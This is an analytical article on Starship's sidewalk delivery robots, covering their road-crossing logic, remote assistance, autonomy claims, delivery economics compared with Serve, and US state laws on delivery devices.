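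Older methods had robots rely on traffic lights or follow pedestrians, which limited where they could cross, as the patent attorney Chris Froud notes in TLI Magazine's *Starship Technologies' Autonomous Delivery Cart*. In the 2024 patent, the software instead builds a chart with distance across the road on one axis and time on the other. Each approaching car blocks out a patch of the chart, covering the strip of road it will occupy and when it will be there. The software then searches for the quickest path across the road that avoids all the patches. A path can include waiting at the curb, and a three-second wait adds three seconds to its total time.

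On the 7 m road, the robot is in the far lane from 2.1 to 4.2 seconds after it sets off. A car in that lane travelling at 50 km/h is a danger if it is between 29 m and 58 m away when the robot sets off. A car only 20 m away will have passed before the robot reaches the lane, so by the chart the robot could set off while that car is still approaching. This is efficient, but the driver cannot know that the robot has calculated this.

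Because the estimates are noisy, the software described in the patent averages them with a record of how cars have passed that crossing before. This should help with ordinary traffic, but it also pulls the estimate for an unusual car toward the ordinary. The robot most needs a correct estimate for one such car, the one overtaking on the wrong side of the road. Repeating the calculation helps, since the software replans about four times a second and the robot moves only 40 cm between plans.

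If a car appears while the robot is crossing, the robot in Korjus and colleagues' design checks that nobody is behind it and then reverses by up to 1.5 m. Once it is past the middle of the lane, it speeds up instead. In the related US patent, *Mobile robot having collision avoidance system for crossing a road*, the robot starts reversing within half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m. Loomets points out that driving in reverse is more dangerous because most of the sensors face forward.

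Korjus and colleagues would much rather have many false alarms than even a few collisions. They still let the software discount some warnings that are probably false, such as a detection of a car coming the wrong way down a one-way street.

### Red lights

At crossings with traffic lights, the robot has to read the signals with its cameras, and it cannot press the button. Starship has asked passers-by to press it, and by 2022 some robots could communicate with the lights directly.

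On October 26, 2026, a Starship robot in Tallinn drove onto a crossing against a red light and collided with a city bus. The driver braked hard, and up to nine passengers were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

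Driverless cars have this problem too. Engineers at the University of Tartu, who put a self-driving car into city traffic, found it harder to tell which lane a traffic light applied to than to recognize the light, so they coded the signals into the car's map.

The Tallinn robot set off because it misread the light, but that doesn't explain why it got in the way of a bus. The software is supposed to look for approaching vehicles during every crossing, whatever the signal shows. The robot's low weight and kinetic energy did not prevent the harm, which came from the bus driver's attempt to avoid it.

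### When a person takes over

Remote assistance has been part of the design from the start. *Forget Drones* (2016), a blog post from the time of the first trials, compared it to a call centre, with software passing stuck robots to staff who might be in London, San Francisco or Thailand. Pärnamaa gave the example of electric scooters suddenly appearing on sidewalks. If the network had never learned to recognize them, its output would conflict with data from the other sensors, and the robot would request help. The 2024 patent includes similar commands for a crossing that let the software abandon autonomous driving or contact an operator.

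According to Starship Technologies' *How do you protect people's privacy?*, assistants see less than the robot does because Starship lowers the resolution of their video feed and blurs identities to protect privacy. If a feed were 640 pixels wide and covered 90 degrees, a car 58 m away would be about ten pixels across. With that picture, an assistant could easily steer a robot around a trash can but would have more trouble judging a gap in traffic.

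A dropped connection matters most when somebody is driving the robot remotely. In the patent's design, collision avoidance runs on board because a server's answer could come too late, so a robot traveling by itself should be able to avoid obstacles without a connection, though it could not call for help. If the connection dropped while someone was driving the robot across a road, the robot would have to finish crossing, retreat or stop by itself, and stopping there would be dangerous. Starship has published little about which of these its robots do.

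The company has reported roughly the same level of autonomy for years, using different measures. The first prototypes had human supervisors. Around 2023, Electro Optics' *Giving machine vision to grocery deliver robots* reported more than 99% autonomy, without saying whether this meant time, distance or trips. In 2026 Smith told Pulse 2.0 that 99% of road crossings happen without human intervention. He put "full autonomy" at more than 95% for an industrial site in Germany run by the chemical company WACKER.

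A robot that needs no help at 99% of crossings can still need it on many deliveries. Starship counts about 200 million crossings and 10 million deliveries, or 20 crossings per delivery, including the trip back. If each crossing has an independent 99% chance of needing no help, the whole trip has a 0.99²⁰ = 82% chance, so nearly one delivery in five would involve a person. Difficult crossings probably account for most of the requests for help, which would lower that share. But Robotics 24/7's *Starship Technologies surpasses 8 million deliveries with autonomous robots* (2025) makes clear that the count also includes driveways, which are usually much easier to cross than roads, so the rate for real roads is likely below 99%.

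Heinla told Koetsier that grocers and delivery apps need 99.9% reliability. Based on these figures, the software could not reach that level alone, and remote staff make up much of the difference.

Starship does not seem to publish how many robots one assistant handles, but the crossing figures allow a rough estimate. Requests at 1% of the 125,000 daily crossings come to 1,250 a day. At a guessed two minutes each, they would take about 42 hours of work, or five to six full shifts for a fleet of more than 3,000 robots. Starship must need more staff than this, because orders bunch up around mealtimes and robots also get stuck away from roads. Still, the estimate suggests that one person could look after hundreds of robots, provided nobody has to watch them between requests.

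### Is it Level 4?

Starship's claim to Level 4 autonomy depends on whether anyone has to watch its robots, since a Level 4 system may use a person's advice but can't rely on a person to notice danger.

Starship's statements about human supervision conflict. In April 2026, Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) claimed Level 4 operation "without active human supervision". The company's undated safety page, written when it had made about 4 million deliveries, describes the robots as "constantly monitored by a remote assistant". Supervision may have loosened in between. But if the monitoring was needed to prevent accidents, the robots were not at Level 4 when the page was written.

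The company has also used the scale loosely. Korjus and colleagues apply Levels 1 to 4 to a robot partly controlled from a remote terminal, which can monitor it, stop it or help it move. By that definition, a robot that needs a person to stop it for traffic could still be Level 4, which SAE's standard doesn't allow.

Starship's claim is believable on the sidewalk, where a robot can nearly always stop safely, and at the curb, where it can wait. Starship Technologies promises in *How do Starship robots cross roads?* that a robot will not cross if it is uncertain. The claim is harder to assess once the robot is on the road, where it has only seconds to get out of trouble. In Tallinn, the software misread the light and drove on, evidently without registering any uncertainty.

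Such an error doesn't disprove the claim, because Level 4 describes who is responsible for the driving, not how well they do it. Estonian regulators are stricter with cars. They require a safety driver inside every remotely driven taxi in Tallinn and prohibit fully autonomous cars, according to IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. Starship's robots cross streets in the same city with no one beside them.

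### Snow, curbs, crowds and distance

Heinla told Koetsier that Starship had "solved everything there is to solve". The robots' record in bad weather supports this claim better than one might expect. They work through winters in Finland and Wisconsin, and Pärnamaa reported that they kept running in Britain during a 2018 snowstorm that closed airports and schools. But snow can bury the edges the robot navigates by, and ice lengthens its stopping distance. If ice cut deceleration to 1 m/s², a robot at 6 km/h would need about 2.2 m to stop, twice the distance on dry ground.

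The robots can climb curbs and, according to Heinla, steps. He also said they "don't really get stuck", but in 2022 Starship acknowledged that they occasionally fell off the curb or got stuck in tight spaces, and invited passers-by to help. Loomets considers grass a poor surface for driving because it is soft, often slippery and hard to turn on. This is a problem when a broken or blocked sidewalk leaves no other way around. The robots stay outdoors, so someone in a fourth-floor apartment has to come down to collect the groceries.

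Crowds slow the robot and make its emergency maneuvers riskier. Korjus and colleagues note that suddenly reversing in a crowd could itself be dangerous, which is one reason they let the software ignore doubtful warnings on streets used mainly by pedestrians. A driverless car rarely has to risk hitting people a meter behind it to avoid a possible collision ahead.

Time limits the robot's range more than the battery does. The Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*, a catalog entry for a 2017 model, gives a delivery radius of 6 km, which would take an hour each way. Heinla described typical trips as a couple of miles, or about half an hour. A larger battery would not shorten either trip, and a faster robot would have the problems that DRU had. The robot can carry 10 kg, which is too little for a big weekly shop but plenty for a dinner order.

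At the end of the 2 km trip, the robot stops as close to the door as it can, and the customer unlocks the lid with the app. If anyone else tries to lift the robot or force it open, an alarm sounds.

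## How Starship grew, and what a delivery costs

Starship's robots have made trips like this more than 10 million times. Ahti Heinla and Janus Friis founded the company on July 3, 2014, after a NASA contest for robots that could collect dust on Mars gave Heinla the idea, and they had a first prototype that August. According to Starship's published timeline, its test fleet had driven 5,000 km by June 2016 and visited 100 cities by September 2017. Most of this was testing, and the company had completed only 1,400 deliveries by the end of 2017, some of them in a takeaway pilot in London.

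Starship started paid service in 2018 in Milton Keynes, a town northwest of London, where residents ordered groceries through its app. The company says it began the world's first commercial Level 4 driving in cities that year, although Serve claimed that first for itself in January 2022. Starship expanded to American campuses in 2019, beginning with George Mason University in Virginia. It then signed up larger partners, including the Co-op supermarkets in Britain, the delivery app Grubhub and Finland's biggest retailer, S-Group. When Amazon ended field tests of its Scout robot in October 2022, Starship had made about four million deliveries. By April 2026 it reported more than 10 million, with over 3,000 robots in eight countries.

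| Year | Deliveries to date | Deliveries that year | Kilometers that year | Service areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 22,500 | 21,000 | 130,000 at most | 5 |
| 2019 | 270,000 | 250,000 | 620,000 | 15 |
| 2020 | 957,000 | 690,000 | 1.5 million | 27 |
| 2021 | 2.4 million | 1.4 million | 3.0 million | 35 |
| 2022 | 4.2 million | 1.8 million | 3.8 million | 45 |
| 2023 | 5.8 million | 1.6 million | 3 million | 74 |
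| 2024 | 7.1 million | 1.3 million | 2 million | 100 |
| 2025 | 9.6 million | 2.5 million | 6 million | 270 "locations" |

The totals come from Starship, and the yearly figures are the differences between them. Yearly deliveries fell two years in a row, from 1.8 million in 2022 to 1.3 million in 2024, while the number of service areas more than doubled. Starship may have counted at different times of year, which would explain part of the drop but probably not all of it.

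New places also brought fewer orders each. An average service area had about 110 deliveries a day in 2022, and an average location had about 25 in 2025. Both averages are too low because they count places that opened late in the year as if they had run all year. Starship also switched from counting "service areas" to "locations" in 2025, and may now count several shops in one town separately. Even so, the drop is large and greatly affects the cost of a delivery.

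### Why campuses came first

More than 50 of the 74 areas that Starship served in 2023 were American campuses. Heinla now describes them as a training ground for the robots. In the company's June 2026 announcement, Starship Technologies (2026), he said that "closed, controlled environments" had been the right foundation in 2018. But Starship was already running a small service on open streets in Milton Keynes, a town with ordinary traffic, before it started at George Mason. It therefore probably chose campuses more because it could get permission and orders there than because of what the robots could handle.

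A university owns its paths, so one agreement can replace a city permit and a round of council meetings. Often the university does not sign the agreement itself. 404 Media's *‘Student Should Have a Healthy-Looking BMI’* reports, based on the university's emails, that Starship's contract at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte was with Compass, the company that ran the dining halls. A few such contractors feed a large share of American students, so a robot company that satisfies one of them can reach many campuses. Sodexo alone oversaw dining at more than 700 colleges and universities when it brought Starship to Northern Arizona University (Robotics and Automation News, 2019).

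Students also order a lot and live close to the kitchens. In 2023 Compass wrote to Starship that Charlotte had nearly 7,000 residents, a "captured" audience with prepaid dining money. Compass said it hoped 3% to 5% of them would order every evening, which is 210 to 350 orders between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If a round trip takes half an hour, 20 robots can deliver at most 200 orders in those five hours. Compass complained that students repeatedly couldn't order through the app because no robot was free, and it asked for more robots. Starship replied that the number of robots on a campus depended on "multiple factors."

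Campus traffic was lighter than city traffic, but crossings still caused trouble. Soon after the March 2023 launch, students at Charlotte reported that robots were waiting 10 to 15 minutes to cross a street. The robots were waiting for walk signals that appeared only when somebody pressed a button. Starship had a remote team dedicated to watching crossings on all its campuses and driving stuck robots across. It also suggested that the university make the signals automatic, and the university asked its police to do so, which few city governments would do for one delivery company in its first month.

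The university also helped in other ways. Students cleaned the robots and, at first, plugged them in to charge. The planned service hub would cost $30,000 to design and about $110,000 to connect to utilities, though 404 Media could not establish who paid. When Starship left, it had about 1,200 robots on some 60 campuses, an average of about 20 per campus. At that average, the hub would cost about $7,000 per robot, which may be more than the robot itself cost.

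### Leaving the campuses

On June 4, 2026, Starship announced that it would wind down its American campus business and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery and hot food delivery in European and American cities. It promised to continue campus service through the start of the new academic year. But on June 10, UNC Charlotte Dining Services told students in its *Campus Delivery Service Update* (2026) that the robots were already gone. Oregon State and North Carolina A&T lost theirs on June 11 and 12, according to Food On Demand's *Starship CEO Explains Decision to Halt U.S. University Operations*. On June 30, Heinla told Fierce Sensors, for *Freshman trauma*, that the wind-down might come sooner than planned. Worcester Polytechnic Institute called the exit "abrupt" in *An Update on Starship Food Delivery Robots* and did not expect new robots until summer 2027.

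Heinla gave Food On Demand two reasons. The first was that campus work is "seasonal and contract-driven", whereas people buy groceries all year. The second was that the robots could move to grocery delivery, but the way Starship ran them on campuses could not. The seasonal argument is strong. If a campus robot is busy on about 230 days a year, it has to make nearly 60% more deliveries on each of those days to match a robot that works all 365. Starship also had a success to copy in Finland, where it says more than 800 of its robots now make about one in five grocery deliveries.

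A less flattering explanation is that moving robots saved money. Campus robots made up 40% of the fleet, and a company that had raised $50 million the previous October could expand in groceries far more cheaply by moving 1,200 robots than by building new ones. Campuses may also have brought in little money. Starship's reluctance to send more robots to Charlotte, where customers were waiting, would make sense if each extra robot earned more elsewhere, though a shortage of robots would also explain it.

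Lack of demand is the least likely explanation. Notre Dame's fleet had grown from 30 robots to 50 since February 2023, and the university's dining service called the exit a "vendor-driven decision", according to The Observer's *Notre Dame food delivery robots join mass exodus from college campuses* (2026). Avride, an Austin robot company, moved in within weeks. Its robots began work at George Mason, Starship's first campus, on August 24, and it planned to be on more than 25 campuses by the end of September, according to Woolsey's *New brand of delivery robots takes over George Mason University’s Fairfax campus* (2026). Avride reached some of them through an agreement with Chartwells, the Compass division that manages food service at about 350 campuses and had previously offered Starship's robots.

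Avride's head of communications told Food On Demand that robots had "become a commodity on campuses". She meant it as evidence of demand, but commodities earn thin margins, which is also a reason to leave. Avride had made more than 600,000 deliveries by late July, most of them before it took over these campuses, and it doesn't disclose how many robots it runs at each one. Its arrival shows that universities want the service, but not whether anyone can make money from it.

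Starship's timing was also odd. Heinla expected to announce contracts with several large American grocery chains over the summer, but the company had named none by late September, according to "Starship robots blast off to bigger markets" (2026) in the University of Tulsa's *Collegian*. The university had no replacement for its robots either.

### The cost of one delivery

Starship says its robots deliver groceries for $3 to $4 less than a courier. Its announcement doesn't include the cost of either, so the only way to check the claim is to estimate each part of the cost and add them up. Most of the figures below are guesses, chosen to somewhat favor the robot. The repair cost comes from the University of Wisconsin, where Starship quoted $74 to replace a broken $19 wheel.

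| Cost | Assumption | Per robot per day |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | $6,000, lasting four years | $4.10 |
| Field staff | One worker at $300 a day for every 30 robots | $10.00 |
| Repairs | One $74 repair a month | $2.40 |
| Theft and loss | 3% of robots a year | $0.50 |
| Total | | $17.00 |

Starship pays these costs whether or not anybody orders. Remote staff cost money only when a robot needs help. Help at crossings came to about 0.4 minutes per delivery in the earlier estimate. Tripling that, to allow for robots stuck elsewhere and for staff waiting between calls, and paying $20 an hour gives $0.40. If a robot makes n deliveries a day, each one costs

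17 ÷ n + 0.40 dollars.

| Deliveries per robot per day | Cost per delivery |
|---|---|
| 1 | $17.40 |
| 2.3 | $7.80 |
| 5 | $3.80 |
| 10 | $2.10 |
| 20 | $1.25 |

The second row is roughly where Starship stood in 2025. The company made 2.5 million deliveries that year, or 6,850 a day, which is 2.3 per robot with a fleet of 3,000. The fleet was probably smaller for much of the year, and with an average of 2,500 robots the figure would be 2.7. The company's count of 125,000 road crossings a day, at 20 per delivery, implies about 2.1 deliveries per robot with 3,000 robots. The robots also use little of their 18-hour battery life for driving, since six million kilometers in a year is about 5.5 km per robot per day, which takes less than an hour.

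Getting more orders is worth far more than building a cheaper robot. Starting from 2.3 deliveries a day, halving the price of the robot saves $1.00 per delivery, halving the number of field staff saves $2.20, and doubling the number of deliveries saves $3.70. The average delivery in 2025 was a 2.4 km round trip, so a robot could make about 20 in a twelve-hour day if orders never stopped, but most orders come at mealtimes.

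Starship's claim is plausible for a good location but doubtful for an average one, and it depends on what a courier costs. If a courier costs $10 per delivery, a robot that saves $3 to $4 must cost $6 to $7, which takes about three deliveries a day. If the courier costs $8, the robot needs about four or five. The 2025 average falls slightly short of both, but Starship made its claim about groceries, which may do better than the fleet as a whole. Supermarkets in Finland take orders all year, and one worker can look after many robots if the stores are close together.

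Heinla may have been comparing the prices a grocer pays Starship and a courier firm, and a company funded by investors can charge less than it spends on the service. The calculation also leaves out maps, insurance, software engineers and the shop worker who loads the bags.

### Serve's accounts

Serve's shares trade on Nasdaq, so it has to publish information that Starship can keep private. Serve started inside the delivery company Postmates, which Uber bought, and became independent in 2021.

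| | Starship | Serve |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Prototype in August 2014 | Robot program in 2017 |
| First paid service without an attendant | 2018, by its own account | January 2022, by its own account |
| Permission | University contracts; no special law in Britain | State laws and city permits |
| Operating envelope | Mapped sidewalks, up to 6.4 km/h | City sidewalks, up to 18 km/h |
| Scale in 2026 | Over 3,000 robots in eight countries | About 2,000 robots in more than 40 US cities |

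The figures for the first half of 2026 come from the company's own results (Serve Robotics, 2026), and those for the third quarter come from *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS* (Sanders, 2026). Cost of revenue is the direct cost of providing the service, excluding research and management.

| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
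|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.0 million | $3.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Cost of revenue | $12.0 million | $12.0 million | $10.4 million |
| Gross loss | $9.0 million | $8.8 million | $7.6 million |
| Net loss | $49.0 million | $64.1 million | $59.2 million |

In the second quarter Serve spent almost four dollars on running its service for every dollar it took in. It spent $132,000 a day, or $66 for each of its 2,000 robots, about four times the $17 assumed above for Starship. At $66, a robot has to make 13 deliveries a day, about one for each hour it is available, to bring the cost per delivery down to $5. In the third quarter the daily cost fell to about $57 a robot.

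The comparison is somewhat unfair to Serve. In January 2026 it bought Diligent Robotics, whose Moxi robots work in more than 25 American hospitals, according to S&P Global, and its accounts mix the two businesses. Serve has also spread its fleet over 40 cities, with about 50 robots in each, so it needs many small field teams. Its robots carry lidar and probably cost much more than Starship's. Depreciation, the yearly share of what the equipment cost, came to about $20 per robot per day if all of it is assigned to the sidewalk fleet. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that $17 a day is optimistic for Starship too. At $30 a day and 2.3 deliveries, a Starship delivery would cost more than $13, and an ordinary courier would not cost $3 or $4 more than that.

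Serve's main problem is also too few orders. On an average day in the second quarter, only 792 of its robots made deliveries, including those in hospitals. Serve publishes growth rates for its deliveries but no total, so the number per robot has to be estimated. Fleet revenue was $2.3 million in the quarter, or $32 a day per active robot. Advertising on the robots made up nearly half of what Serve earned from food delivery, so delivery fees brought in perhaps $16 a day per active robot. If the average fee was $7, which is a guess, each active robot made two or three deliveries a day.

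Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told investors in August that deliveries for Uber had fallen after 17 quarters of growth because the robots were getting less use than expected. He attributed this to disagreements with Uber over how to assign orders and run a mixed fleet of robots and couriers (call transcript, Serve Robotics, 2026). He also said that almost two-thirds of delivery orders in Serve's areas were out of reach because the robots did not fit how restaurant kitchens handle orders. Serve cut its forecast for 2026 revenue from $26 million to between $9 million and $10 million and said it did not expect to renew the Uber agreement in 2027. A day later Uber disclosed that it had sold its entire stake in Serve (Axios, *Serve Robotics plots new strategy after breakup with Uber Eats*, 2026).

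Sanders reported that Serve's daily deliveries through DoorDash and Grubhub more than tripled between the end of June and the end of September. Serve also raised its forecast to $12 million, but its cash and securities fell from $240 million to $198 million over the same three months. At that pace, they would last a little over a year.

Running the robots accounts for only a small part of Serve's losses. In the second quarter, its gross loss was $8.8 million, while it spent $20.3 million on research and development and $24.8 million on general administration. If every delivery had broken even, Serve would still have lost more than $55 million.

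### Whether the early start has paid

Starting early gave Starship most of a decade of experience on real streets, a large share of one country's grocery deliveries and, by its own count, more deliveries than all its competitors combined. But it did little to keep customers from switching. George Mason University had used Starship's robots since 2019, and Avride replaced them over one summer.

Starship has raised more than $280 million, about $28 for each delivery it has made. If each of those 10 million deliveries had saved $3.50 compared with a courier, and Starship had kept the whole saving, it would have earned $35 million, an eighth of what investors put in. Earning back the rest would take another 70 million deliveries, or 28 years at the 2025 rate. Starship expects its grocery business to grow tenfold in two years. If all its deliveries grew that much, it would take about three years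 from that point.

In November 2025 Serve Robotics (2025) also projected that its revenue would grow tenfold in 2026. It now expects a little over four times its 2025 revenue, including some from the hospital robots it bought. Its cumulative losses had reached about $381 million by the end of September.

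## Virginia's 2017 law and the state laws that followed

Regulation accounts for little of Starship's and Serve's losses. Robot companies helped write the rules they work under in much of the United States, starting with Virginia, the first state to allow sidewalk robots statewide. The governor approved one of two companion bills on February 24, 2017, and the law took effect that July, according to Starship Technologies' *Virginia Passes Pioneering State-Wide Legislation to Allow Personal Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* (2017). By then, Starship had made fewer than 1,400 deliveries worldwide.

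### What the 2017 act required

Legislators added delivery robots to Virginia's motor vehicle code instead of passing a separate robot law. The Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; operation on sidewalks and shared-use paths* (2017) required the robots to be electric and meant mainly for carrying property on sidewalks, crosswalks and paths shared with cyclists. They had to weigh less than 50 pounds (23 kg) without cargo, have a maximum speed of 10 mph (16 km/h), and be able to operate with or without a person controlling or monitoring them. SiliconANGLE's *Virginia becomes the first state to allow delivery robots to use sidewalks* (2017) reported that the weight limit included cargo, which would have made the law much stricter. For example, a 45-pound robot carrying 22 pounds (10 kg) of groceries would have exceeded the limit by 17 pounds.

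The act put most duties on the operator, meaning the company that controls or monitors the robot, or an agent at least 16 years old. Customers who order a delivery and businesses that only arrange one are not operators, so the duties fell on Starship rather than the shop. The main duty was to supervise the robot, which could use a sidewalk or crosswalk only while an operator was "actively controlling or monitoring" it. Even robots that could travel alone needed this supervision, but the act did not limit how many robots one person could watch.

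The equipment rules were short. Each robot needed a plate with the owner's name, contact details and a device number, and at night a headlight visible from 500 feet and a red reflector. It also needed brakes that could bring it to a "controlled stop", but the act set no stopping distance. At 10 mph, with the half-second delay and firm braking assumed earlier, a robot needs about 4.2 m to stop, four times as far as at 6 km/h. Robots could not carry hazardous materials, including ammunition, or travel on a road except to cross it. The act required no insurance.

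On a sidewalk or crosswalk, the robot had the rights and duties of a pedestrian. It had to obey walk signals and yield to actual pedestrians, and drivers had to treat it like a pedestrian at crosswalks.

Counties, cities and towns could ban robots from designated sidewalks and crosswalks if they posted signs. The penalty for a violation was at most $50.

### Why a robot is not a vehicle

The most valuable clause for the companies was an exception that kept delivery robots from being classed as motor vehicles. Virginia's code defined a vehicle as any device that can transport people or property on a highway, and a motor vehicle as a vehicle that propels itself. "Highway" covered the entire width of any street open to traffic. A delivery robot crossing a street is a self-propelled device carrying property on a highway, so without the exception it would have been a motor vehicle.

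Virginia's legislators excluded delivery robots from the legal definition of a vehicle, which already excluded trains and devices moved by human power. Because a motor vehicle must first be a vehicle, this one exception freed robots from the rules for motor vehicles. Tennessee's law has the same effect. According to the summary in LegiList's *SB 1625* (2026), it exempts robots from requirements for financial responsibility, licensing, titling and registration. Virginia also exempted robots from its rules for businesses that haul property for hire.

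Without such a law, the robots' legal status was uncertain. When Washington State considered its own bill in 2019, the sponsor called their status a gray area and asked whether a robot was a motor vehicle, Claims Journal (2019) reported. Amazon was already testing Scout in the state. A company can run six robots with attendants despite that uncertainty, but building a thousand would be reckless.

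A state cannot exempt anyone from federal safety standards, but those standards do not apply to sidewalk robots. Clemens (2026) points out in *States Should Learn from China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots* that the robots fall outside federal motor vehicle law because they run on pedestrian infrastructure. As a result, a company entering Virginia in 2017 faced very little regulation and did not have to file an application, pass a test or wait for a permit.

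### Who wrote the early laws

According to SiliconANGLE, the Virginia bill's two sponsors, Ron Villanueva and Bill DeSteph, drafted it with Starship. Villanueva called it "a joint effort" in Starship's announcement. Quartz's *Four US states already legalized delivery robots* reported that the company later helped with laws in Idaho, Wisconsin and Florida. Starship's robot weighed about 45 pounds at the time, five pounds under Virginia's limit. The other three states set their limits at 80 pounds. A spokesperson in Wisconsin said they had simply doubled the weight of Starship's robot, according to Independent Women's *Delivery Robots Get Legislative Green Light in Two States* (2017).

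These limits shut out Marble, a competitor that was testing robots of more than 80 pounds in San Francisco. Its chief executive, Matt Delaney, called the limits unreasonable and said Marble had modeled its robots on electric mobility scooters, which people already accept on sidewalks. Starship denied trying to exclude anyone and said it had not known other companies' robot specifications, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Legislators, Don’t Thwart Robot Delivery*. The institute's analyst, Charles Hughes, thought local governments could adjust the weight limit for a heavier robot, but in Virginia they could only ban robots.

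Starship's denial may well be true. Legislators who ask one company what a delivery robot weighs will probably set a limit close to the answer. Villanueva defended the 50-pound limit as the weight at which pedestrians would feel safe, but safety poorly explains the combination of weight and speed limits. Virginia allowed a 50-pound robot to travel at 10 mph, which gives it 227 J of kinetic energy, but did not allow a 100-pound robot to travel at 4 mph, which gives it about 73 J. The strict weight limit favored Starship, whose 4 mph robot did not need the lenient speed limit.

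The weight limits would have become a problem for Starship too. Its safety page now lists a robot's weight as about 80 pounds, which is over the limit in Virginia's original law and right at the limit in the other three states.

Amazon and FedEx, which had bigger robots, lobbied next. Carl Hansen, head of government relations at Coco, told Supply Chain Dive that state laws often differ depending on which company led the effort. He said Starship led in 2017 and 2018, followed by Amazon and FedEx in 2019 and 2020. *Amazon and FedEx Push to Put Delivery Robots on Your Sidewalk* (2020), a Wired article that the Teamsters republished, reports that the two companies backed bills in more than a dozen states in 2020 and that at least six became law. Idaho now allowed robots of up to 200 pounds, and Utah set no weight limit. Utah legislators called theirs "the R2D2 bill" after a visit from FedEx's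 robot. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said in the same article that the companies wanted to shape the law "before everyone starts talking about it."

### From 50 pounds to 500

Virginia rewrote its law in this second wave. *Local authority to regulate or prohibit delivery robots on sidewalks and streets*, an account by the Virginia Association of Counties (VACo), says the original bill would have raised the weight limit from 50 to 200 pounds and removed local governments' power over robots. VACo negotiated with the sponsor, Senator Dave Marsden, and won back their power to ban robots from designated sidewalks. The bill that passed set the weight limit at 500 pounds.

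The table compares the original act with the Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; changes related to devices* (2020). The 2020 rules were still in the Code of Virginia, under *Personal delivery devices*, in July 2026.

| | 2017 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight without cargo | Under 50 lb | Up to 500 lb |
| Speed | 10 mph | 10 mph on sidewalks and crosswalks |
| Roads | Crossing only | Roadside travel where there is no usable sidewalk and the speed limit is 25 mph or less |
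| Supervision | Active control or monitoring | No requirement |
| Identification | Owner's name, contact details, device number | Device number and a visible way to identify the operator |
| Insurance | None required | $100,000 in liability coverage |
| Hazardous materials | Banned | Allowed under federal rules |
| Legal status | Not a vehicle | Not a vehicle or motor vehicle, whatever other laws provide |

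The end of the supervision rule attracted less attention than the weight limit but may matter more to the business. The 2017 wording was an obstacle to running a fleet that people watch only when a robot calls for help, which is cheaper. Since 2020, Starship has been able to run such a fleet legally in Virginia. Other states kept their supervision rules, including West Virginia and New Hampshire, which require an operator to monitor or control the robot.

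The same act requires each operator to carry at least $100,000 of insurance for all its robots combined. If the Tallinn bus collision had happened in Virginia, that minimum would have provided about $11,000 for each of the nine passengers reported hurt. Companies can buy more, and large ones presumably do.

### How much energy the limits allow

Fifty pounds is 22.7 kg, and 10 mph is 4.47 m/s, so the most energetic empty robot that Virginia allowed in 2017 had

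½ × 22.7 × 4.47² ≈ 227 J.

Ten times the weight gives ten times the energy. The table applies the same formula to several states' limits.

| State and place | Weight | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | 50 lb | 10 mph | 227 J |
| Wisconsin, 2017 | 80 lb | 10 mph | 363 J |
| Georgia, sidewalks | 500 lb | 4 mph | 363 J |
| Georgia, under its 2026 bill | 500 lb | 7 mph | 1,110 J |
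| Virginia since 2020, sidewalks | 500 lb | 10 mph | 2,270 J |
| Pennsylvania, sidewalks | 550 lb | 12 mph | 3,590 J |
| Virginia since 2020, roadside | 500 lb | 25 mph | 14,200 J |
| Pennsylvania, roadside | 550 lb | 25 mph | 15,600 J |

Pennsylvania's sidewalk limits come from Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. For roads, *U.S. States That Have Legalized Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs)* (Gerald Y., 2020) lists Pennsylvania among the states that allow 20 to 25 mph, and the table uses 25 mph. Virginia's code sets no roadside speed limit specifically for robots, so the only ceiling is the posted limit. The weights exclude cargo, so a loaded robot has more kinetic energy. With 10 kg of groceries, the 50-pound robot in the first row would have 327 J.

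Even the 15,600 J in the last row is only about a fifth of the kinetic energy of a 1,200 kg van at 40 km/h. But Virginia's 2,270 J applies on sidewalks, among pedestrians. Domino's DRU, which weighed about 190 kg, had to keep to walking pace on Queensland's sidewalks but could legally travel at 10 mph on Virginia's.

Separate limits on weight and speed can also mislead. Supply Chain Dive contrasted Georgia, which allowed 500 pounds at 4 mph, with New Hampshire, which allows 80 pounds at 10 mph, as an example of states disagreeing. Both limits allow the same kinetic energy. Georgia's legislature has since passed a bill to raise its limit to 7 mph. Clemens calls this a nudge, but it would triple the energy. A limit in joules would be more consistent and would let a company choose between a light, fast robot and a heavy, slow one. An energy limit would not be enough by itself, since a bigger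 robot also takes up more of the sidewalk.

West Virginia limits delivery robots to 12 mph on sidewalks and 20 mph on roads but sets no weight limit, so the law does not cap their kinetic energy. Oddly, it does set a 100-pound weight limit for "mobile carriers", devices that follow their owner within 25 feet.

### What states leave to cities

State laws differ more on how much power local governments have than on equipment requirements. Preemption, in which a state bars local governments from making stricter rules of their own, ranges from almost complete in some states to almost nonexistent in others.

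| State | May a city ban robots? | What else applies locally |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | No | No limits on hours or zones |
| New Hampshire (2022) | No | Reasonable restrictions, after hearing from stakeholders |
| Louisiana (2026) | No longer | Safety rules consistent with state law |
| Virginia (2020) | On designated sidewalks and crosswalks | Safety rules for roadsides, but no taxes, licenses or design rules |
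| Tennessee (2026) | Yes, for public safety | Safety rules consistent with state law |
| Maryland (2021) | State law does not prevent it | Operators give 30 days' notice and obey local laws |

*West Virginia Code §17C-24* bars local rules that conflict with the state's, "including, but not limited to, restricting the hours or zones of operation," so a city there cannot keep robots off a crowded street during a festival. Much of the text matches New Hampshire's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* almost word for word, and one clause still defines hazardous materials by citing a New Hampshire statute. New Hampshire, however, lets cities restrict robots as long as they do not ban them.

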